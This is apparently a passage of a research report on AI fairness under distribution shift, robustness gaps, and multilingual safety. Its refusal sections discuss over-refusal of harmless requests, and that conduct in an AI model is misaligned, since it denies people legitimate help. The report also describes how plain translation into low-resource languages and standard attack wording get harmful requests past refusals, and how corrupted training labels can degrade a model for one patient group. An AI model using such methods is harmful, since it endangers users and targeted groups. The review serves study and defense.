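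A small gap can also grow when both groups change in the same way. Suppose a model performs equally well for groups A and B on short prompts but 30 points worse for B on long ones. The overall gap is 3 points if 10% of each group's prompts are long, and 27 points if 90% are.

### When equality carries over

*Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (An, Ding and colleagues, 2022) proves that a model with equal error rates across groups keeps them when only the groups' proportions change. The measure is equalized odds, which compares the groups' error rates separately for each correct answer. A toxicity filter satisfies equalized odds if it misses the same share of toxic comments from each group and wrongly flags the same share of harmless ones.

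This is because, as in the report's first worked example, a group's error rates depend on the filter and what the group's comments look like, not on the group's size. Any existing gap in error rates between groups would therefore stay the same too.

The result also holds if toxic comments become more common in one group, as long as the toxic comments and the harmless ones each look the same as before. But the groups' overall accuracy may no longer be equal. Suppose the filter correctly classifies 95% of harmless comments and 70% of toxic ones in both groups. If the toxic share of B's comments rises from 20% to 60%, B's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, even though the error rates for each type of comment are still equal across the groups.

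An and colleagues prove a similar result for other features of the input, such as length. If a model has equal error rates for both groups at every length, the rates stay equal when the mix of lengths changes. The proof assumes that length is independent of group, so A's prompts and B's must get longer together, as in the last row of the table. It doesn't cover a change in B alone, so it is consistent with the example above, where a gap appeared even though the model was equally accurate for both groups at each length.

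A model that performs equally well across groups is not guaranteed to do so when people send it kinds of input that were missing from its training data. An and colleagues trained image classifiers to identify gender from photographs of faces, and gave some of them extra training to equalise error rates between racial groups. On new photographs from the same collection, one classifier with the extra training had an average gap in error rates of 2.4 points, compared with 4.8 for a classifier without it. On a different collection, the benefit disappeared, with gaps of 9.8 and 9.9 points, and the accuracy of both classifiers fell from about 93% to 74%. Language models train on far more varied data, so these figures are weak evidence of how large the effect would be for a chatbot.

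### Limits on how large the gap can become

If a developer can't show that a gap between groups will stay the same, the next best option is to show a limit on how much it can grow. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) derive such limits for models that output "yes" or "no" in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*. Their main examples use demographic parity, which compares how often the model outputs "yes" for each group, regardless of whether "yes" is correct.

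The first limit is for covariate shift, where the inputs change but the right answer to any given input doesn't. For each input *x* from group *g*, let the weight *w*ᵍ(*x*) be how common *x* is in use divided by how common it was in the test data. Let *V*ᵍ be the variance of these weights over the test data, which is zero if the group's inputs haven't changed, and let β*ᵍ* be the share of the group that got a "yes" in the test. For two groups,

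gap in use ≤ gap in the test + √(β*ᴬ*(1 − β*ᴬ*)*V*ᴬ) + √(β*ᴮ*(1 − β*ᴮ*)*V*ᴮ).

The same argument works if we replace "the model says yes" with "the model is right", so we can apply it to the short and long prompts. Short prompts fall from 80% to 40% of B's inputs, which gives them a weight of 0.5, and long prompts rise from 20% to 60%, which gives them a weight of 3. The variance of the weights is 0.8 × 0.5² + 0.2 × 3² − 1 = 1. B's accuracy in the test was 90%, so its term is √(0.9 × 0.1 × 1) = 0.3. A's inputs haven't changed, so its term is zero. The formula therefore limits the gap to 30 points, three times the actual gap.

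The limit is loose because it allows for the worst case, in which the prompts that become more common are exactly the ones the model gets wrong. An evaluator who knows the model's accuracy on short and long prompts can calculate a tighter limit. The standard deviation of accuracy by length across B's test prompts is 10 points. Using that in place of √(0.9 × 0.1) gives a limit of 10 points, which is exactly right.

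The second limit is for label shift, here meaning that one right answer becomes more common but the inputs that go with each answer stay the same. Equalized odds doesn't change, as the previous result showed, but demographic parity can. With two groups,

gap in use ≤ gap in the test + *B*ᴬ|*t*ᴬ − *f*ᴬ| + *B*ᴮ|*t*ᴮ − *f*ᴮ|,

where *B*ᵍ is the most that the share of true "yes" cases in the group could change, *t*ᵍ is how often the model says "yes" to those cases, and *f*ᵍ is how often it says "yes" to the others. Suppose a filter flags 90% of toxic comments and 10% of harmless ones in both groups. If the toxic share of B's comments might change by 20 points and A's can't change, the gap in how often the filter flags each group's comments can grow by at most 0.2 × 80 = 16 points.

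A perfect filter would have a limit of 20 points, and one that flagged comments at random would have a limit of zero. Chen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and guarantees that fairness will carry over. The trade-off is more a reason to be careful with demographic parity than a reason to prefer inaccurate filters, because an accurate filter should flag more of a group's comments if more of them are toxic.

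To use either limit, a developer has to know the gap in the test, the kind of shift, and the most that each group's data could change. Before launch, the developer can only guess how much the data could change. After launch, the developer can estimate the weights from unlabelled prompts, but only if they know each user's group. Real changes also mix both kinds of shift, and Chen and colleagues note that the two limits can't simply be combined without further information.

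They checked the limits on about 1.6 million US census records from 2014 to 2018. The task was to predict whether someone earned over $50,000, and the groups were women and men. When they moved a classifier from one state to another, the demographic-parity limit was useful only for some of the classifier's possible cut-offs. When they moved it from 2014 to 2018, the label-shift limit was higher than the true change, as it should be, and of the same order of magnitude.

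A later method, from Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi's *From Fragile to Certified* (2025), doesn't require anyone to specify the weights. It calculates the largest gap that any distribution within a chosen distance of the test data could produce. The distance is roughly how far the data points would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. The method keeps each point's group and correct answer fixed, so it covers changes within groups but not changes in the groups' sizes. For a chatbot, someone would also need to define the distance between two prompts, which is hard because deleting "not" can reverse a question.

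### When the visible features miss something

A developer with labelled test data and unlabelled prompts from real use can estimate the model's new accuracy by reweighting the test prompts to match the current mix. In the example, reweighting by length gives the correct accuracy for B, 80%. But this works only if length captures every relevant change.

Suppose half of B's long prompts in the test were routine, with 90% accuracy, and half needed several steps of reasoning, with 50% accuracy. If three-quarters of the long prompts in use need several steps, B's accuracy is 0.4 × 95 + 0.15 × 90 + 0.45 × 50 = 74%, but a developer who reweights only by length will still estimate 80%.

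Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, give a limit on this kind of error. What the developer misses may be outside the text, such as who wrote it. It may also be in the text but missing from the numerical summary that a program uses to compare prompts. Their limit is

|estimated loss − true loss| ≤ ρ × *C*₁ × *C*₂ × σ × ν.

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the terms in the example are:

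| Term | Meaning | Value for B |
|---|---|---|
| σ | Typical difference between the actual loss and the loss predicted from the visible features | 0.28 |
| ν | Size of the visible shift (the square root of the mean squared weight, or 1 if there is no shift) | 1.41 |
| *C*₁ | How much of the remaining variation in loss the hidden features would explain | 0.32 |
| *C*₂ | How much the hidden features would add to the shift | 0.47 |
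| ρ | How strongly the hidden features' effects on the loss and on the shift go together | 1 |

The product is 0.06, or 6 percentage points, which is exactly the error in the 80% estimate. The developer can calculate σ and ν, which multiply to 0.4, but the other three factors depend on features that nobody has recorded. The true product of those three is 0.15. A developer who guessed 0.05 would conclude that B's accuracy was at least 78%, and one who guessed 0.3 would conclude that it was at least 68%.

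Lin and colleagues suggest choosing the guess by hiding a known feature and measuring how much it mattered. With some labelled data from real use, one can also work backwards from the model's true performance. Those labels would already show how the model is doing now, so the second approach is mainly useful for learning what kinds of change the visible features tend to miss.

Lin and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 using a well-known set of competition mathematics problems as the test data and altered versions of the problems as the new data. Reweighted estimates were too optimistic when the alterations were superficial, and more so when they changed the logic of the problem. They also trained small models to minimise the worst-case loss. A moderately pessimistic guess improved performance on new data, but a very pessimistic one made it worse.

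The limit applies to a model's overall performance, so a developer interested in equality has to calculate a separate limit for each group. If group A's accuracy is known to be 90% and group B's is 80% give or take 6 points, the gap is between 4 and 16 points. Using the same guess for both groups would be risky, because the program that compares prompts may miss more about B's kind of English if it was built mainly on A's. Like any reweighting, the method also can't help with a group whose way of writing is absent from the test.

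### Evidence from real prompts

The earlier comparison of requests to OpenAI's models showed that what people ask differs by time, place and type of user. Seegmiller and Preum also measured how these differences affect performance, using their LENS framework. They produced 81 models by fine-tuning three open-weight models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on each of 27 sets of real prompts and the answers that OpenAI's models had given.

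They then compared the models in 192 settings. In each, one model had trained on prompts from a different period, user group or place than the test prompts, and the other, the matched model, had trained on prompts from the same source. Both answered the same 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. The table shows how the first model did, alongside the MAUVE similarity scores from the earlier comparison.

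| What differed | Settings | MAUVE | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Seegmiller and Preum summarise these results as large performance drops, with a "73% average loss". This is the share of comparisons that the first model lost, not a 73% fall in performance. If its answers were always slightly worse than the matched model's, it would lose 100% of the comparisons, though users might hardly notice the difference.

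The study also compares two models on one group's prompts to test whether the group would do better with a model trained for it. This is closer to the regret standard than to a performance gap, which is the difference between one model's results for two groups. A model could do worse than the matched model in every group and still perform equally well across groups.

The measured shift alone is hard to square with the losses. Prompts from different user groups were slightly more alike than prompts from different times, yet the loss rate across user groups was twice as high. Tokyo and California had a MAUVE score of 0.54, the same as the average for time, but the model trained on the other place's prompts lost 77% of comparisons, compared with an average of 44% for time.

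Part of the reason is probably that the models in the time comparisons had overlapping training data. For example, when the test prompts came from month 7, one model had trained on months 0 to 3 and the matched model on months 0 to 7. Half of the matched model's data therefore came from months 0 to 3, and only about an eighth came from month 7. The first model lost 53% of these comparisons and won 30%. A matched model trained only on month 7 might have won by more, so the time results may understate how much old training data hurts performance.

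The data did not overlap for user groups and places, but a few heavy users may have had a large influence. Seegmiller and Preum found that heavy users often sent the same template with small changes. They removed exact duplicates, but the matched model could still have trained on near-copies of the test prompts, which would overstate how well it performs for new users from the same group.

The results for places suggest the same problem. Five of the nine places were American states. The average MAUVE score across all places was 0.05, so the pairs of American states must have averaged below 0.2, which means they were typically less alike than California and Tokyo. This is probably because a handful of people sent many of the prompts from each place, not because people in Michigan and Pennsylvania want such different things from a chatbot. Two of the published examples from Pennsylvania are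 requests for scripts about college sports teams, and two from Massachusetts ask for a "vividly detailed" story.

The groups are also imprecise. Seegmiller and Preum treated each IP address as a user, so a whole office could count as one person, and someone whose address changed could count as several. A "late adopter" may therefore be an early user with a new address. The supposedly English data also include at least one French prompt, from Paris. If there are many like it, some of the measured difference between places comes from language.

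Training two models on separate random samples from the same group and comparing them would have been a useful control. Seegmiller and Preum used random samples as a baseline for MAUVE, but not for the loss rates. GPT-4o's preferences probably don't explain the lopsided results, since it also judged the time comparisons, and those came out fairly even. But without the control, we can't tell how much of the 87% is due to differences between groups of users. The study is good evidence that training on one narrow set of users is risky for a small model, but weak evidence about large commercial models, which train on much broader data.

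Seegmiller and Preum read 30 pairs of prompts from different times and found that the later ones tended to be longer, with more detailed instructions about format. They deliberately picked pairs that showed the shift strongly, so the pairs can't be used to estimate how common the change was, but the example of short and long prompts involves the same kind of change.

### Testing again after launch

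In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) used data from 1.74 million operations on US veterans to study models that predicted complications after surgery. They trained the models on data from 2013 and tested them every three months until 2023. These were ordinary statistical models, not language models, but few language models have been in use long enough for such a study.

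The models were initially more accurate for women than for men, and this gap grew for all three outcomes: death, readmission and pneumonia. The pneumonia model's accuracy also fell faster for Black patients than for White patients. Updating that model on recent data from all patients made it more accurate for both groups, but the new racial gap remained.

The pneumonia model's risk estimates became less reliable for men while staying about as reliable for women, so the gap in reliability narrowed, an accidental case of levelling down. Updating the model improved the estimates more for men, who had 91% of the operations, and the gap in later years was wider than it would have been without the update. An alarm that went off only when the gap grew would have missed the men's decline and then gone off in response to the update that improved their estimates. A developer should therefore monitor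 each group's score as well as the difference between them.

Providers can also change a commercial model without the customer doing anything. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked models from five providers whether to invest in startups, varying only the founder's name and university. A year later, the providers had retired two of the four models tested in September 2025, and a third was no longer available through the same service. The fourth had the same name and still offered more money to founders from elite universities, but the extra amount had fallen by about a fifth. The replacement models also favoured these founders, by different amounts.

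Providers promised zero to six months' notice of such changes, but New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year. Facchini recommends repeating audits whenever the model changes and asking providers to state the exact model version with every response.

Facchini's comparison used the same startup pitches throughout, so it could detect changes in the model but not in its users. To detect changes in users, a developer needs fresh samples of each group's prompts. In the example of short and long prompts, rerunning the original test would still give 90% for both groups even after B's accuracy had fallen to 80%.

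## Unequal protection under attack and across languages

Testing a model on fresh samples of ordinary prompts shows how it performs for each group in normal use, but not under attack. A model can answer ordinary inputs equally accurately for two groups even when an attacker can change its answers much more easily for one group than for the other.

### The robustness gap

Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, studied this difference in image classifiers and called it robustness bias. A classifier in effect divides all possible images into regions, one for each answer, separated by decision boundaries. A small change to an image near a boundary can change the answer.

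Let *s*ᵍ(τ) be the share of group *g*'s correctly classified images that lie more than a distance τ from the boundary. An attacker who can make changes only up to size τ can't make the classifier get these images wrong. The robustness gap between groups A and B is

|*s*ᴬ(τ) − *s*ᴮ(τ)|.

Nanda and colleagues give a toy example with two classifiers that are both 100% accurate on the same set of round points and crosses. An attacker can flip the first classifier's predictions for 70% of the round points but only 30% of the crosses, a robustness gap of 40 percentage points. With the second classifier, the attacker can flip 30% of each, so there is no gap. Comparing ordinary accuracy across the two groups would not reveal this difference between the classifiers.

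Because *s*ᵍ covers only inputs the model gets right before the attack, a group's accuracy under attack is *a*ᵍ × *s*ᵍ. In the earlier example, the attack reduced A's accuracy from 95% to 90% and B's from 75% to 45%. About 95% of A's correct answers survived, but only 60% of B's, so the robustness gap was about 35 points. If the developer raised B's ordinary accuracy to 95% and 60% of its correct answers still survived, B's accuracy under attack would be only 57%.

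A program can calculate the distance to the boundary exactly in a simple model, but in a deep neural network it has to estimate the distance, for example by searching for the smallest change that makes the network fail. The true distance can't be larger than the one the search finds, but it may be smaller. If the search works less well on one group's images, that group will look safer than it is.

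Nanda and colleagues checked their estimates on 151 groups of objects or people from five image datasets. Two estimates based on attacks each matched the exact calculation on the direction of the gap for 125 groups. An estimate based on guaranteed safe distances matched it for only 101, while guessing would be right for about half of the 151.

They then trained several networks to predict people's ages from photographs. Photographs of Black people tended to be closer to the boundary in every network, and photographs of Asian people tended to be further away. The size of the gap varied between networks trained on the same photographs, so the data can't be the only cause. Some of the gap came from earlier training on other images and remained after fine-tuning. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that predicting age from a face is a flawed task and chose it only to show that such gaps exist.

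### Corrupted data and training against attacks

An attacker who can alter the training data can create a performance gap between groups. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) simulated this with 26,684 chest X-rays by corrupting the training labels of one group of patients at a time. The resulting models missed pneumonia more often in the targeted group, and sometimes in groups of similar age, but overall performance stayed about the same. The effect of targeting women or men also appeared in tests on two other collections of X-rays.

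Such damage is harder to notice when the group is small. If a group has 5% of the pneumonia cases and the model misses an extra 40% of them, the overall rate of missed cases rises by only 2 percentage points. If the group had half of the cases, the same damage would raise the overall rate by 20 points, which a hospital would probably notice.

Testing each group separately would reveal the problem only if the test labels were correct. If they contain the same errors as the training labels, the model's missed cases will count as right answers. Honest mistakes could do similar damage, for example if doctors had underdiagnosed one group for years and the model learned from their records.

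Developers often defend a model with adversarial training, which means training it on attacked inputs as well as ordinary ones, but this can also widen the gap between groups. If the training minimises the mean loss, the larger group's attacked inputs count for more, just as its ordinary ones do. Suppose accuracy under attack is 60% for A and 50% for B, and adversarial training raises it to 85% and 60%. Both groups are better protected, but the gap has grown from 10 points to 25. The new model is better by the maximin standard but worse by the standard of equal performance.

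### Refusals in 23 languages

The distance between two prompts is hard to define, so most studies of unequal protection in language models measure behaviour instead. They give a model the same harmful requests in several languages and count how often it refuses or answers unsafely. Many of these requests are plain translations with no attempt at disguise, so if a model complies with them in one language but not another, an attacker can get around its refusals with little more than a translation.

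Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three small open-weight models from 2024 in 23 languages. They sorted the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. The ten high-resource languages, such as English and Japanese, each made up more than 1% of it, and the six low-resource languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) each made up less than 0.1%. The test set had 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each language.

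| Model | Harmful requests refused, high-resource | Harmful requests refused, low-resource | Harmless requests refused, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 32.5% | 5.9% |
| Average | 87.9% | 43.9% | 9.8% |

In the seven languages in between, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean, the average refusal rate for harmful requests was 78.9%. Most of the drop therefore occurs in the languages with the least text online.

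The refusal rate for harmful requests can be misleading on its own as a measure of how well a model protects speakers of a language. Qwen2.5-7B refused 43.5% of harmful requests in Yoruba, the highest rate among the six low-resource languages, but it also refused 39.8% of harmless ones, so it was barely distinguishing between the two. Aziz and colleagues call the difference between these rates selectivity. It was only 3.7 points in Yoruba, compared with 29.8 in Sinhala.

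A model can also fail to refuse a harmful request without giving dangerous help, for example by answering a request in Amharic with nonsense. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* that another small model, Qwen-3-8B, still failed on 63.8% of harmful requests in Swahili after safety training, but 57.1% of its answers were invalid and only 6.7% were unsafe.

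The figures from Aziz and colleagues are good evidence that models refuse less often in low-resource languages, but not that these models give dangerous help more than half the time, because the study does not separate unsafe answers from useless ones. GPT-4o-mini, which they used to identify refusals, agreed with people on 92.5% of 600 examples. It tended to label too many answers as refusals, and its errors may differ between languages.

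### Newer models in up to 60 languages

*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) counts only unsafe answers. Its dataset, MSafeTemp, uses templates to produce many versions of each harmful request in other languages. It also includes harmless requests with nearly the same wording, to measure over-refusal. One part of the test covers 60 languages and starts from 200 requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test. The other part covers 44 languages and starts from 500 requests, often less direct, in the WildGuardMix dataset.

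The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered unsafely, first for the original English and then averaged over the translations. The "harmless refused" columns show over-refusal.

| Model | HarmBench: English | HarmBench: translated | HarmBench: harmless refused | WildGuardMix: English | WildGuardMix: translated | WildGuardMix: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
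| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 17.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 45.1% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0% | 1.9% | 25.1% | 0.7% | 2.8% | 29.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% | 0.8% | 3.2% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% | 6.7% | 5.6% | 12.8% |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 10.2% | 4.3% | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% | 3.2% | 14.2% | 7.5% |
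| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 6.1% |

Olmo-3.1-32B appeared perfectly safe on the 200 English requests from HarmBench, but it complied with about one in seven translated requests. Llama-3.3-70B did worst in English. Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B averaged under 1% compliance throughout, so weak protection outside English is not inevitable.

Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance or wording. Llama's 13.0% in English has a margin of error of about 4.7 points, so the difference from its 5.3% for translations is probably real. Its 6.7% and 5.6% on WildGuardMix are too close to tell apart. The English column uses each request's original wording, while the translations include paraphrases. On WildGuardMix, paraphrasing alone raised the share of unsafe answers by up to 3.7 points, which could explain much of the increase for Gemma. Paraphrasing had no such effect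 on HarmBench, so it can't explain Olmo's increase there.

The averages could also hide a badly protected language. A model that complied with 24% of harmful requests in one language and none in the other 58 would average 0.4%, the same as Qwen3.5.

Neuwinger and colleagues also replaced details in the requests with local ones, such as organisations or events known in the country. Most models complied with these versions slightly less often than with plain translations. But when only these details differed, models failed on largely different requests in the generic and local versions. Testing only translations would therefore miss some of the harms that matter locally.

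#### How much of the over-refusal is real?

GPT-OSS-20B gave unsafe answers at a low rate, but it also refused 31.8% of the harmless requests based on HarmBench and 45.1% of those based on WildGuardMix. But when safety experts who together spoke 11 of the languages reviewed a sample of the data, they agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels, compared with 91% of the "harmful" ones. They often thought a softened or fictional version of a request still sounded harmful.

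If 35% of the supposedly harmless requests really were harmful, all the refusals in GPT-OSS's 31.8% refusal rate could in theory be correct. Under the same assumption, its 45.1% rate would mean it refused at least about 15% of the requests that really were harmless.

Qwen3.5's results suggest that most of the disputed requests were borderline at worst. It refused only 3.5% of the harmless requests based on HarmBench, so if 35% of those requests were disputed, it answered at least nine-tenths of the disputed ones. Yet it gave unsafe answers to only 0.4% of the clearly harmful requests. Both models received the same requests, so the difference between them is better evidence than either model's exact over-refusal rate.

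When Neuwinger and colleagues added standard attack wording to the localised requests, the share that Apertus-v1.5-8B answered unsafely rose from 1.8% to 24.6%. Qwen3.5's share stayed below 0.1%, but it refused 31.1% of harmless requests with the same wording added. Few ordinary users would write that way, so these refusals are less worrying than refusals of ordinary requests would be.

### Commercial models

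The direction of the gap also varies between commercial models. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in English and Mexican Spanish with 363 adversarial scenarios written by professional red-teamers and translated by people. Nine native speakers of each language rated the answers. The table shows the share of ratings in which they found any harm, even mild harm, in answers to the text-only prompts.

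| Model | English | Mexican Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 17.7% | 10.5% |
| Pixtral Large | 55.4% | 33.3% |
| Qwen Omni | 30.5% | 36.4% |

Qwen Omni's rate was higher in Spanish than in English, while GPT-5's was lower. Different people rated each language, so more lenient Spanish-speaking raters might explain a lower rate, but leniency would tend to lower every model's rate. Ford and colleagues note that the ranking changes, with Pixtral Large the most vulnerable model in English and Qwen Omni the most vulnerable in Spanish. No single correction to the English scores would predict the Spanish ones.

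Spanish is a high-resource language, and the evidence on commercial models in low-resource languages is weaker. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful prompts in English but only 35% to 55% in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala. With only 14 prompts per language, the margin of error on the 35% is about 25 percentage points. The program that counted refusals searched mainly for English phrases such as "I cannot", so it could count a refusal in Yoruba as compliance. The English prompts were also blunt, while the others presented the request as history, folklore or fiction. The result justifies a better test but doesn't show how large the gap is.

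A ranking of languages by safety on plain requests may also not hold under attack. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) found that English was the safest of ten languages for plain requests but the least safe under one type of attack.

### Why models refuse less in some languages

One explanation is that models don't understand low-resource languages well enough to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues call this the common view but argue that it is incomplete, because a model often does distinguish the two internally but fails to act on the distinction. A model that can't recognise harm in Khmer needs to learn more Khmer, whereas one that recognises it and answers anyway may need only a small adjustment.

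To test their account, Aziz and colleagues looked at the models' activations, the lists of numbers that a network computes as it processes a prompt. They averaged the activations for harmful prompts in the ten high-resource languages, did the same for harmless prompts, and took the difference. The difference gives a direction, *v*. For any new prompt *x* with activations *h*(*x*), the harmfulness score is

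*s*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) · *v*,

which is higher the further the activations lie in the direction typical of harmful prompts.

They then checked whether the score still worked in other languages by measuring its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The AUC is 0.5 for a score no better than chance and 1 for a perfect score. It was above 0.85 in most languages, including some in which the models rarely refused. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages tended to score lower than those in high-resource ones.

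A model could then distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones and still fail to refuse. Suppose, for example, it refuses when the score is above 6. In English, harmful prompts score about 10 and harmless ones about 2, so it gets both right. In Khmer, harmful prompts score about 5 and harmless ones about 0, so the model refuses neither, even though the two are still easy to separate.

When Aziz and colleagues artificially raised the score, refusals returned in many cases, and low-resource languages needed a larger increase. This is evidence that the score affects refusal and isn't just correlated with it.

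An AUC of 0.85 still leaves a lot of overlap between the scores for harmful and harmless prompts. If the two sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, the best possible threshold would classify only about 77% of prompts correctly. The prompts were also not matched pairs, so the AUC may partly reflect differences in topic. In Khmer, a model might associate words about weapons with danger without being able to tell a threat from a history question. A fairer test would use pairs that differ only in the harmful detail, as MSafeTemp does.

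#### Evidence that the signal is missing

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion from similar measurements. They studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, with native speakers correcting the translations. Let *r* be the difference in average activations between harmful and safe prompts in English, and *r*ˡ the same difference in another language. They calculate how much of the English signal remains as

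retained share = (*r* · *r*ˡ) / (*r* · *r*) × 100%.

In the main results, the retained share for translated prompts was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of language and model, and negative in six of them. In the remaining combination, Swahili in Llama, it was 27%.

A low retained share doesn't by itself contradict Aziz and colleagues, because the retained share reflects only the gap between harmful and harmless scores, while AUC also depends on how much the scores vary. Suppose harmful prompts score 10 points higher than harmless ones in English but only 0.8 points higher in Twi, a retained share of 8%. If scores in Twi typically vary by 0.3 points around their averages, the AUC is still about 0.97. If they vary by 3 points, it is about 0.57, barely better than guessing.

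The negative results are harder to reconcile. A negative result means that harmful prompts scored lower on average than safe ones, which would normally put the AUC below 0.5. Oppong and colleagues found negative results for Amharic in Llama and for Swahili in Qwen2.5, but Aziz and colleagues found AUCs well above 0.5 for the same languages in models from the same families. The studies used different prompts and measured different layers. Aziz and colleagues also derived their direction from ten languages instead of English alone, which may have made it less dependent on features specific to English.

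Oppong and colleagues suggest that models may encode the concepts without connecting them to refusal. They base this on the close similarity, within each language, between the activations for literal translations and for culturally adapted versions. But this shows only that a model processes the two versions alike, which it might also do if it understood neither. They also didn't measure whether the models refused, so the study can't show which internal differences lead to failures.

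### Calibration with a few examples

If the harmfulness score is informative but too low, a developer can adjust the threshold for each language. Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on the models' activations in high-resource languages, then calibrated it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. During use, the classifier steers the model towards refusing or answering without changing its parameters. The table shows the averages for the six low-resource languages.

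| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Harmful, not refused: classifier missed them | Harmful, not refused: classifier flagged them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% → 62.7% | 13.5% → 20.2% | 12% | 25% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.3% → 90.8% | 10.1% → 11.3% | 9% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.5% → 48.0% | 5.9% → 6.5% | 26% | 26% |

The average refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while over-refusal rose by about 3 points. That is a large gain from 64 examples per language, but the new rate is still about 20 points below the original rate in high-resource languages. Scores on a multilingual exam hardly changed, and answers took at most 2.2% longer.

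The cause is disputed, and the last two columns show that no single explanation fits all three models. Nearly all of Gemma's remaining failures were requests that the classifier missed, so better recognition should help. Most of Qwen's were requests that the classifier flagged but the model still didn't refuse, so a better threshold would do little. Llama's failures were split equally between the two kinds.

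The target-language examples mattered most for Llama. Its selectivity fell from 26.6 to 19.0 points with a classifier calibrated only on high-resource languages, but rose to 41.5 when the calibration included target-language examples. Over-refusal remained a problem for some groups. After calibration, Yoruba speakers using Qwen got more protection from harmful answers, but the model also refused 48.6% of harmless requests in Yoruba, up from 39.8%.

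### Using the model's English behaviour to train it

Another approach makes the model's behaviour in other languages more like its behaviour in English. Qin and colleagues do this through self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that is given more information. The teacher copy receives a harmful request in both English and the target language, with an instruction to reason in English and answer in the target language. The student copy receives only the target-language version. Training moves the student's probabilities for each next word towards the teacher's, so nobody has to write example answers in languages such as Bengali or Swahili.

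The training gives more weight to words where the teacher is confident and the student disagrees. Each word's weight, before rescaling, is

(teacher's confidence) × (1 − student's probability for the teacher's preferred word).

If the teacher's confidence is 0.9 and the student gives the teacher's preferred word a probability of 10%, the weight is 0.81, but it falls to 0.045 if the student already gives that word a probability of 95%. The first words of a refusal therefore tend to get more weight than the polite phrases that follow.

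Qin and colleagues trained four models on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tested them in these and six other languages. On MultiJail, a multilingual safety test, Llama-3-8B's average failure rate fell from 21.2% to 2.0%. In Swahili, which was not in the training data, it fell from 69.5% to 4.1%. The model's scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests stayed the same or improved.

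Some of the other training methods tested widened the gap between languages. One was ORPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. It reduced Llama-3-8B's average failure rate from 21.2% to 11.1%, and its rate in Thai from 10.8% to 0.3%. But it raised the failure rate in Swahili, which was already the highest of any language, from 69.5% to 77.5%.

Self-distillation is also limited, because the model must already behave safely in a high-resource language and be able to write in the target language. The method therefore suits a model like Olmo-3.1-32B, which gave 0% unsafe answers in English on HarmBench, better than it suits Llama-3.3-70B, which gave 13.0%. Qwen-3-8B gave many invalid answers in Swahili because of its limited ability in the language, which safety training can do little to fix.

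The main results don't include an over-refusal rate, so some of the improvement could come from refusing more requests of every kind. The general knowledge scores show that the models still answered exam questions, but those are easier to recognise as harmless than a question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix.

### Training on templates

Neuwinger and colleagues trained models to refuse the harmful requests and answer the harmless ones helpfully. They used templates to turn 2,000 English requests into training data in 44 languages. They first fine-tuned each model on example answers, then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. The table shows four models before training and after both stages. The first two columns come from MSafeTemp's HarmBench requests, and OR-Bench is a separate test of over-refusal.

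| Model | Harmful requests answered unsafely | Harmless requests refused | OR-Bench requests refused | School mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 82.6% → 34.6% | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 83.2% → 38.4% | 80.2 → 72.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 52.5% → 49.8% | 83.0 → 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 4.6% → 24.8% | 84.0 → 68.5 |

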